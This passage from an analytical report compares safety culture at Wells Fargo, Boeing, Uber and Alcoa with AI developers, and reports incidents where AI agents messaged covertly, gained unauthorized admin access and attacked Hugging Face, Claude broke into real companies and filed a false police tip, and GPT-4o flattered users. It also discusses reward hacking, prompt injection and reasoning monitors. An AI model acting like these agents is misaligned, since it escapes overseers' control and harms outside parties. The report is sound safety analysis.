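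The cap made further growth depend on the company fixing its problems. Managers had lost little by putting off fixes while the company could expand without them, but under the cap, each year of delay meant they would lose business to rivals.

Wells Fargo executives expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve within a year or so, but they found gaps in the bank's controls, according to Levitt in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*. The bank had no adequate system for making sure staff processed deposit bags, and a manager investigating a customer's complaint found a heap of them unopened in a branch closet. The bank had to check thousands of processes for similar gaps. Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive about two years into the cap, hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls. Panels questioned the executives responsible for each repair, scored their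 work from 1 to 100, and sent them back if the score was too low.

Levitt estimates that Wells Fargo missed out on about $36 billion of profit in the first seven years of the asset cap, nearly 200 times what it had paid in 2016. Other large US banks expanded their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% during the cap, while Wells Fargo's barely moved, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after outside reviewers had examined the bank's improvements (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

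The bank has been free to grow for only a year and a half, so it is too early to know how well the new habits will last. A change of leadership may also explain some of the improvement that appears to come from the cap. The seven years also show that correction can be slow even when managers want it. By the end, the bank's own managers wanted the repairs finished as much as anyone, but they had to find faults that their predecessors had failed to look for over many years.

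### Boeing's orders and the 737 MAX

Airlines had ordered about 5,000 of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners by late 2018. That year, the company's revenue passed $100 billion for the first time, and its operating profit was about $12 billion.

Boeing had begun the program from a weaker position, in danger of losing major customers after its European rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a more efficient version of Airbus's short-haul aircraft. Designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more than putting larger engines on the 737. Barkett and colleagues explain that a modified 737 could also spare airlines the expense of training their pilots in simulators. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down. Engineers later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor.

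Some people at Boeing saw the danger. In a September 2020 report, the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a fault in one sensor could trigger MCAS. The FAA, which certifies new aircraft, had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees, some of whom knew about the simulator session but did not tell the agency. When Boeing surveyed the employees doing this work in 2016, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on safety questions.

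Boeing argued for the new design by telling regulators that MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46, as Kroll and colleagues recount. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, so its good record was poor evidence about software that used only one. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly from earlier shuttle flights before they launched *Challenger*.

In June 2018, while Boeing was increasing production to meet its orders, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 program to halt the line. He wrote that parts were arriving late and exhausted employees were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, the program's head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. He was recalling the exchange after the crashes, which the official investigations blamed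 on MCAS rather than faulty assembly. His account still resembles the finding on metal mines, where high prices led to more injuries by making every lost hour more expensive.

In October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a repair, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for pilots and began rewriting the software while the aircraft kept flying. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

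Boeing replaced its chief executive, changed the software and lost its authority to issue the safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to put back four bolts. Nobody died. Boeing had lost money every year from 2019 through 2023, which should have ended the weakness in safety if profit had been sustaining it. However, habits formed in profitable years may have outlasted the profits, or Boeing may have been too short of cash to afford better work, which would fit the resources claim.

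After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, making Boeing's growth depend on correcting its problems, much as the Federal Reserve had done. In September 2025 the FAA agreed to let Boeing issue some of the safety certificates again. In October, after inspecting Boeing's production lines, it raised the limit to 42 a month.

### Uber before and after 2017

Of the three companies, Uber most resembles an AI developer, because it was growing fast and had a very high valuation but no profit. In 2016, it had revenue of about $6.5 billion and lost about $2.8 billion, excluding its China business. Investors still valued it at almost $70 billion.

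The best-known warning came from Susan Fowler, an engineer who had already left Uber. She wrote in February 2017 that her manager had propositioned her on her first day on his team, and that when she reported him, the personnel department told her he was a high performer and this was his first offense. She also wrote that she later met other women who said they had reported the same man. Mitch and Freada Kapor, early investors in Uber, published a letter the same month saying that they had tried for years to influence the company in private and had reached a dead end.

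Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its workplace. A second law firm examined 215 complaints, and Uber dismissed 20 people. Holder's team recommended giving some of chief executive Travis Kalanick's powers to other managers and dropping official values that employees had used to excuse bad behavior, including "toe-stepping" and "always be hustlin'." The board accepted every recommendation in June 2017. About a week later, five large investors demanded that Kalanick resign, and he did.

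The investors acted while revenue was still rising quickly, so growth had not made them ignore the problem altogether. But they acted only after months of public scandal, including a campaign to delete the app and a trade secrets lawsuit from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. An investor who hopes to sell shares to the public soon has good reason to remove an embarrassing chief executive, even if the company's culture stays the same. The five also held enough votes to make their demand hard to resist, and investors in other private companies may lack that power.

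Changing Uber's chief executive did not solve the problems in its self-driving unit. In March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, emailed executives to warn that its cars were hitting things far too often. In the email, which The Information published that December, he wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Five days after he sent it, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona.

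The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the immediate cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

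Uber's self-driving unit was not a commercial success. It had no significant revenue and was far behind Waymo, and The New York Times reported that its managers were anxious to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth ride that April. The case seems to fit the pressure claim, although the tests were funded by investors who believed in Uber as a whole. A business that relied on its own sales could not have put those cars on the road. Easy capital did not make the managers complacent, but it let the unit keep operating while it was behind its competitor.

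Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them nine months later with two people in each car and tighter speed limits. Investigators credited it for these improvements. Nobody can tell how long the changes would have lasted, because Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020.

### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa in 1987, he told investors that his first priority was to make it the safest company in America. Alcoa was profitable and already had fewer injuries than the average American manufacturer. If commercial success lets weak safety culture persist, we would expect Alcoa's managers to have been content with its safety record.

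O'Neill set a goal of no injuries. Whenever someone got hurt, the head of the business unit had to tell him within 24 hours and explain how to prevent it from happening again. By the time he retired in 2000, injuries that kept someone off work had fallen from 1.86 to about 0.2 a year per 100 workers, while annual profit had grown several times over.

In Cyert and March's terms, Paul O'Neill gave Alcoa an aspiration level for safety that it missed almost every week. A company with tens of thousands of workers will keep missing a goal of zero injuries, however good its sales are, and at Alcoa each miss started a search for causes. The reporting rule also kept middle managers from deciding that an injury was too minor to mention.

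O'Neill also refused to let good results excuse a manager. In 1996, a Benedictine nun told Alcoa's annual meeting that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. O'Neill investigated and found that the unit had not properly reported the incidents to headquarters. He dismissed the executive in charge, Robert Barton, whose business had been growing strongly. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, Tolstedt's results had protected her from a much longer list of complaints.

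Aluminum prices and acquisitions also affected Alcoa's profits, which management writers usually present as the reward for its safety. O'Neill's rules made managers report injuries, but they did not make anyone report a corrupt middleman. In 2014, Alcoa agreed to pay $384 million over bribes to officials in Bahrain, in a scheme that US regulators dated back to 1989, two years after O'Neill took over. Alcoa still shows that a prosperous company can keep correcting its faults for more than a decade without a catastrophe to prompt it.

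### Judging a culture by its results

People tend to infer from a company's profits that it has a good culture. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, calls this the halo effect, psychologist Edward Thorndike's term for drawing specific conclusions from a general impression. Journalists admired the computer maker Dell's discipline and attention to customers when it was thriving, then called it complacent when it faltered, although it had been looking for new markets for years. Rosenzweig also describes experiments in which Barry Staw told groups at random that they had performed well or badly. People who believed their group had done well remembered it as more united and more open to change.

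*In Search of Excellence* (1982) and *Built to Last* (1994), two of the bestselling business books that Rosenzweig criticizes, list Boeing as a model company. The second book presents McDonnell Douglas as Boeing's less impressive competitor. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and a popular explanation of the 737 MAX's problems is that the smaller company's habits ruined a great engineering culture. That may be true, but if the earlier praise rested largely on Boeing's results, part of the supposed decline is only a change in how people described the company.

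The same error could make the shielding claim look true when it is false. A profitable firm seems healthy until a scandal, and afterward people remember it as arrogant. More interviews would not help because, as Rosenzweig points out, a large body of evidence cancels out random errors but not errors in the same direction. The remedy is evidence that does not depend on knowing how well the company was doing.

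Wells Fargo's auditors rated the culture of its Community Bank division "Strong" for 2013 and 2014, but only "Satisfactory" for 2015. Allegations of misconduct had peaked at the end of 2013 and then fallen. The auditors therefore gave their highest rating when behavior was at its worst, and lowered it when behavior was improving but the bank's reputation had begun to suffer. They also cited other grounds for their ratings, such as the standing of the division's risk managers, so good results were not their only reason.

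Choosing cases because they ended badly creates a separate problem. Suppose 100 profitable companies and 100 unprofitable ones each ignore a serious warning, and ten in each group have a disaster, so profit makes no difference. But the profitable companies are bigger and better known, so investigators publish full inquiries into nine of their ten disasters and only three of the unprofitable companies' ten. A reader of the 12 inquiries would conclude that success is dangerous, and would never hear of the 180 companies that ignored a warning and had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own cases, including Boeing, can establish how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

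### How success entered the decisions

Some of the evidence withstands both objections because people wrote it down before they knew the outcome. In Wells Fargo emails from 2013, executives treated the dismissal of 1% of the staff as good news. Documents from the time also record the simulator session and the question about the single sensor at Boeing. Pierson's conversation about profit and Fowler's about her manager each depend on one person's memory and deserve less weight.

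The records show several ways in which good results weakened the response to a warning. Stumpf took sales and survey scores as evidence about conduct, which is close to superstitious learning. Tolstedt's track record gave her the standing to keep the risk officer away from her staff, whatever anyone believed about the misconduct. She also made a calculated decision to keep the January sales drive because she could see how much business it brought in. These problems need different remedies. Better data might have changed Stumpf's mind, but it would not have given the risk officer authority over Tolstedt.

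Each case involved pressure. Wells Fargo's branch employees faced sales goals that half of the regions would miss, Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, and Uber's engineers were trying to catch up with Waymo. None of these companies was comfortably ahead at every level when it ignored a warning, so the cases can't show that success alone would have been enough to make a company do so. Only the Wells Fargo case provides clear written evidence that executives used good results to dismiss a warning about something else.

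The two banks in Wells Fargo's 2004 memo, which had changed their incentives and seen fewer employees cheat, might have made a better test. It would help to know whether they were more or less profitable than Wells Fargo at the time. But because they fixed the problem early, nobody investigated their decisions as thoroughly as Wells Fargo's, where the investigation searched 35 million documents.

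## Safety incidents at AI developers and how they were handled

No outsider has searched an AI developer's records as thoroughly as investigators searched Wells Fargo's. Most of what the public knows about incidents at AI developers comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. Still, four incidents since 2025 are documented well enough to compare what staff knew beforehand, what commercial interest was at stake, who noticed the problem, and what the company gave up to correct it.

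### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the required pre-release tests measured it. The results of those tests looked good, as did those of a trial in which OpenAI recorded how a small number of users rated and used the new model. The company had to decide whether the testers' unease justified holding back an update that users liked, and it released the update.

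ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A subscription business depends on people liking the product and coming back, although their approval is not the same as revenue. Of the four incidents, the GPT‑4o one has the clearest record of a developer putting a commercially valuable result ahead of a warning. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the experts.

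Users' approval was also poor evidence of whether the model was flattering them. The update had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and OpenAI later concluded that this had probably made it more agreeable. A model that has learned to please people will tend to win their approval even when it flatters them. Wells Fargo's executives made a similar mistake when they trusted customer surveys that their own branch staff had distorted.

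OpenAI corrected the fault quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was easy because the old version still existed and users could go straight back to it. OpenAI also promised that bad behavior such as deception could now block a launch even if the measurements looked good, and that it would give testers' judgments more weight. OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account, so the case offers little support for the claim about commercial pressure.

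### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on separate tasks, found a way to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

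According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security alert led responders to more such activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and let testing resume on July 7. The activity that ended at Hugging Face began on July 8.

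OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. Responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached the people higher up who needed it, much like the 2004 memo at Wells Fargo.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of June 27. One plausible explanation is that staff were used to seeing models cheat. The company calls reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, a common problem in training and testing. People who see models cheat every week may not be alarmed when a model cheats in a new way. That would be normalization of deviance, and it could have happened without anyone thinking about revenue.

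The commercial stakes were high. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that both companies had filed for stock market listings and released new flagship models within the same fortnight that June, while calling for AI development to slow down. But the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The evidence that a launch date affected the testing is still the answer executives reportedly gave to the two worried employees.

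Monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That version adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. Safety therefore costs a developer more when business is good and high demand leaves it short of computing power, just as it cost the metal mines more when prices rose.

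Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and a day later staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. By then it could hardly have hidden that role, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

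### What OpenAI changed, and at what cost

On August 18, OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused a large training run, as news reports had said. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI acted partly because of the break-in, but it had also found early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it might have slowed down for that reason alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had done this before.

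OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof onto those who want to continue after a serious alert. In June, the test went on because nobody judged that it had to stop. Under the new rules, if the monitoring software raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Before the *Challenger* disaster, the burden had shifted the other way, onto the people who urged caution. OpenAI is also drawing up rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

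Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At that quarter's rate, OpenAI earned as much in roughly one to three hours. The delays to research must have cost far more, but OpenAI has said only that the cost was great. OpenAI continued working on products for customers throughout, so the pause is weak evidence of whether the company would give up current sales for safety.

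METR's investigation could not settle how OpenAI's managers had behaved. Its three investigators spent six days at the company, but their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own response. They had more than a thousand very long records of what the agents did and left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for deeper investigations in which researchers could interview staff.

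*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, published by Straight Arrow, reports that security expert Marcus Hutchins saw OpenAI's first announcement more as publicity than as a confession. Announcing that a model can break into another company does advertise the model's ability. But the August reports also revealed that staff had let the test run on June 27, which is hard to see as good publicity.

### Anthropic's search and the false police tip

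OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could have reached the internet, and they found three incidents in which it had, Fortune (2026) reported. In those incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the break-ins, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A contractor, Irregular, had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic described as a misunderstanding.

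Haunschild and Miner found that firms do not tend to avoid behavior that failed elsewhere, so Anthropic did better than their research would predict. But the search also showed that the company had known little about its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused some training and moved teams to security work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software the company also built, which blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person.

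On July 18, during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, the model submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not told it not to submit forms. The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They found that it had been recorded as spam and had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

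Anthropic's first review had covered cybersecurity tests, but the false tip came from ordinary web browsing. Cyert and March would have expected this, since people who look for a fault start close to the symptom. The wider search took longer. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In fact, 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the police. The type of failure depends on when Anthropic found the tip. If it found the tip only in the fall, it had been monitoring these tests poorly for months. If it found the tip in August, it was slow to tell the people affected.

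The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also run commands on outside servers and got around restrictions on data that sites charged for. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems a fair description of the results. But no safeguard at Anthropic had stopped the tip, which did no harm because it ended up in spam.

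Anthropic took the substantial precaution of cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It has not quantified the drawbacks. These may include some loss of safety, because tests without live internet access reveal less about how a model will behave when customers use it on real websites.

Anthropic disclosed the incidents when its revenue was growing about twelvefold a year and it was six weeks away from listing its shares, although a simple version of the shielding claim implies that it would have stayed silent. It also had a selfish reason to be open, because investors can sue a company that hides serious risks when it sells them shares. The disclosure did not spoil the listing. Anthropic's market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Huamani (2026), in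 *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. This is some evidence that a company can be open about incidents without much financial harm, and also that investors did not punish Anthropic much for the incidents themselves.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

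xAI had received a warning months earlier. In August 2025, it released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter at The Verge found that it produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. Victims and journalists noticed the new images within days, since anyone could see them.

Governments acted before X restricted Grok's image tools. On January 2, 2026, India gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about Grok's sexualized images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded answers on January 5, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on January 8. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, although people could still use the separate Grok app for free. The British government objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and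 Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualized pictures of people when its reporters asked, even when the reporters said those people had not consented.

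xAI's first restriction cost it nothing and might even have brought in subscribers. Its commercial position depends on the measure. Bloomberg reported revenue of about $107 million and a net loss of $1.46 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which is a poor result beside OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But on January 6, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, more than it had sought. The investors had probably made up their minds before the images spread, so this does not prove that they were indifferent. It does mean that xAI could afford to upset advertisers and customers for a while.

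### When nothing visibly goes wrong

In December 2025, seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were treating the absence of visible harm as proof of safety. His essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI model follows them. Major developers acknowledge that their products are vulnerable, but they keep releasing agents that could delete files or leak data, and each month without a famous disaster makes this look more reasonable. According to daily.dev's summary, Rehberger concluded that companies skip controls such as isolation and human oversight to move faster.

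Willison (2025) had the same worry and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic damage. Rehberger's argument fits the events of June 27 fairly well, when agents were already breaking the rules of a test but had not visibly hurt anyone, and the test continued. It also fits the restart on July 7, when the service was working again and the known weaknesses had been blocked.

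Rehberger blames both competition and complacency, but his evidence does not separate them. When a company publishes warnings about prompt injection, at least its security staff have not mistaken a lack of incidents for safety. The company may have weighed the risk against the disadvantage of falling behind and deliberately gone ahead. Rehberger's explanation also does not depend on revenue. A developer with few customers could draw the same false comfort from a year without incidents, and would probably have more such years, because attackers have less to gain from its products.

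### Shielding or learning

The time between the first known sign of trouble and a firm response varied widely.

| Incident | First known sign | Response | Days between | What prompted the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts before launch on April 24, 2025 | Rollback began April 28 | At least 4 | Users' reactions |
| Hugging Face break-in | Late May 2026 | Tests stopped by July 20 | About 55 | A security alert |
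| False police tip | The tip itself, July 18, 2026 | Internet access cut by October 9 | At most 83 | Anthropic's own checks |
| Grok images | Late December 2025 | Limits for all users on January 14, 2026 | About 20 | Public anger and regulators |

The gap between the first two rows could easily reflect how visible each problem was and how long it took to fix, rather than growing complacency as OpenAI's revenue rose steeply. Hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery, while only a few engineers could see the agents' messages. Securing the test systems also took weeks of work, compared with a day to undo the update.

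The decision to launch the GPT-4o update fits the claim that commercial success shields weak safety culture, because OpenAI let a good result with users outweigh a warning from experts. The later correction looks like learning, but its reach was limited. In 2025, OpenAI concluded that a skilled person's unease should be able to stop a product launch even when the measurements look good. Yet in 2026, staff who noticed something strange in an internal test still had no clear rule for stopping it. It would be harsh to call this the same mistake, since different teams made the two decisions and a research test is not a launch. But it does suggest that OpenAI repaired the process that had failed without asking where else it might be giving people's doubts too little weight.

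OpenAI's response in August 2026 went further by changing who had authority over decisions and giving up research time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. But the pause followed a public disaster, after which almost any firm would act. The stricter test will be whether OpenAI keeps up its monitoring after the controversy has died down and a rival is about to release a better model.

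Anthropic is the best example of learning among the four, because it searched for faults after a rival's accident and before anyone had accused it. Its revenue also grew fastest, which counts against the idea that growth always weakens the response to a warning. This may instead support the resources claim, since searching records on this scale takes money and computing power. xAI had the weakest response and the smallest revenue of the three. If success is measured by revenue, this seems to be evidence against the shielding claim. But all three companies could raise money easily, so success by that measure can't explain why their responses differed. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has also long opposed restrictions on what Grok may produce, and might have resisted them at any level of revenue.

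### Disclosure and the missing comparison

Companies that search hard for incidents report more of them, a bias that also distorts airlines' incident counts. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Disclosure affects both how many incidents a company seems to have and how blameworthy it looks. The most damaging facts about OpenAI, that staff saw the agents' activity in May and let a test continue in June, come from its own report. xAI has published no comparable account of what its staff knew before Grok began undressing people in images, so critics have no similar evidence to cite. Google DeepMind and Meta are not in the table. They may have had fewer incidents, looked for them less or published less, so their absence is not evidence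 of a better culture.

Even perfect disclosure would leave the effect of revenue unknown, because every company in the table had plenty of capital. If a developer close to bankruptcy would also have let the test continue on June 27, then revenue made no difference to that decision, but the record of these four incidents would be the same. Gaba and Greve could test the shielding claim on airlines because they could compare profitable and unprofitable airlines that had suffered similar accidents.

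Researchers could make a similar comparison using mistakes like the contractor's at Anthropic. Testing firms often work for several AI developers, some much poorer than others. If many of them had used the same faulty test environment, researchers could compare how soon each developer checked its records after learning of the fault, and how much work it stopped in the meantime.

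## What insiders, written safety policies and outside ratings show

Nobody has yet compared how rich and poor AI developers respond to the same fault, so outsiders have to infer their habits from published safety policies, staff accounts and ratings by other organizations. Much of this evidence is about wording and reputation, which are only loosely connected to what managers do when a test result threatens a launch.

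### How careful organizations drift

Barkett and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that four mechanisms from research on past disasters now operate at AI developers. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle to a launch. False assurance leads people to treat each uneventful release as proof that the next will be safe. Structural secrecy means information about a danger gets lost between departments and levels of management, even if nobody hides it. Independent oversight erodes when a regulator and a company grow so close that the company checks itself, as Boeing employees did on the FAA's behalf.

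Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators had become used to handling small faults informally, so the plant's written procedures no longer described how they ran it. When a relief valve stuck open, they misread the state of the reactor. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are in a worse position than the organizations in the case studies, because none of the companies is much more than a decade old and all four mechanisms affect them at once. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. The review is weaker support than it seems, because researchers who study normalization of deviance usually pick places where they expect to find it.

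None of these mechanisms involves revenue, so the shielding claim also requires that commercial success strengthen at least one of them. Anthropic has documented a possible case. Until July 2026, it had to share its full model risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate widely, especially given its "ongoing growth". In a staff of 5,000, 200 people would be 4%. The restriction may be wise, because a larger company has more people who could leak secrets, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice if a report understates a danger.

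Barkett and colleagues accept that AI developers discuss their own dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did, and that such talk is part of some developers' commercial brand. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose examining what came before each policy revision and the direction of the change. They expect a company that is learning to make its thresholds stronger or more precise, and one that is drifting to adopt more permissive language and more provisions that depend on what rivals do. They leave the test for others to carry out.

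### Eight revisions

The table shows how the test applies to eight revisions of three safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Date | Developer | Main changes | Stated reason | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Looser: full tests every six months instead of three. Tighter: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests left no time for better ones | An internal review had found the latest tests three days late |
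| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Tighter: security levels, and an approach to deceptive models. Looser: adoption may depend on rivals | Safeguards protect society only if all developers use them | The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model two weeks before |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Looser: persuasion no longer a tracked risk; safeguards may fall if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Other policies cover persuasion; rivals may change the level of risk | OpenAI launched its o3 model the next day |
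| May 2025 | Anthropic | Looser: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Insiders add little to the dangers in question | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Tighter: a threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews of some internal uses | Its own research on manipulation and loss of control | No obvious trigger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Looser: no promise to pause alone. Tighter: regular risk reports, with outside review of some | Rivals, unclear test results and the political climate | Two weeks before, Anthropic had called one threshold increasingly hard to rule out |
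| July 2026 | Anthropic | Looser: fewer staff see full risk reports; a narrower reading of the research threshold. Tighter: must disclose redactions | Secrecy, growth and a definition that was hard to apply | Internal debate about the definition |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter: compulsory monitoring when training its strongest models | The old framework no longer fits the models | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking |

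OpenAI's response in August 2026 is the clearest case of learning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in corrected that estimate, and the new requirement addresses the fault directly. Pachocki's explanation is kinder to OpenAI than that of the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring, because misjudging a model is less blameworthy than ignoring a warning.

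OpenAI's April 2025 revision looks most like drift, because it let the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Developers do not always weaken their policies when a competitor does. Five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list of dangers, although OpenAI had just removed the closely related risk of persuasion.

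Anthropic's May 2025 revision fits neither category. It followed no known accident or obvious move by a rival, but it came eight days before a launch to which the security standard would apply. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers depended mainly on large numbers of outside users. That may be correct, but a company has an obvious interest in reaching such a conclusion shortly before a launch, and the proposed test does not account for a company's own deadlines.

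Timing is a poor guide in any case, because rivals release models so often. Suppose they release 20 important models a year at random times. The chance that at least one comes out in the two weeks before a given revision is

1 − e^(−20 × 14/365) ≈ 54%

More than half of all revisions would therefore follow a competitor's release even if everyone at the company had ignored it. The content of the revisions is better evidence than their timing.

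### Promises that depend on rivals

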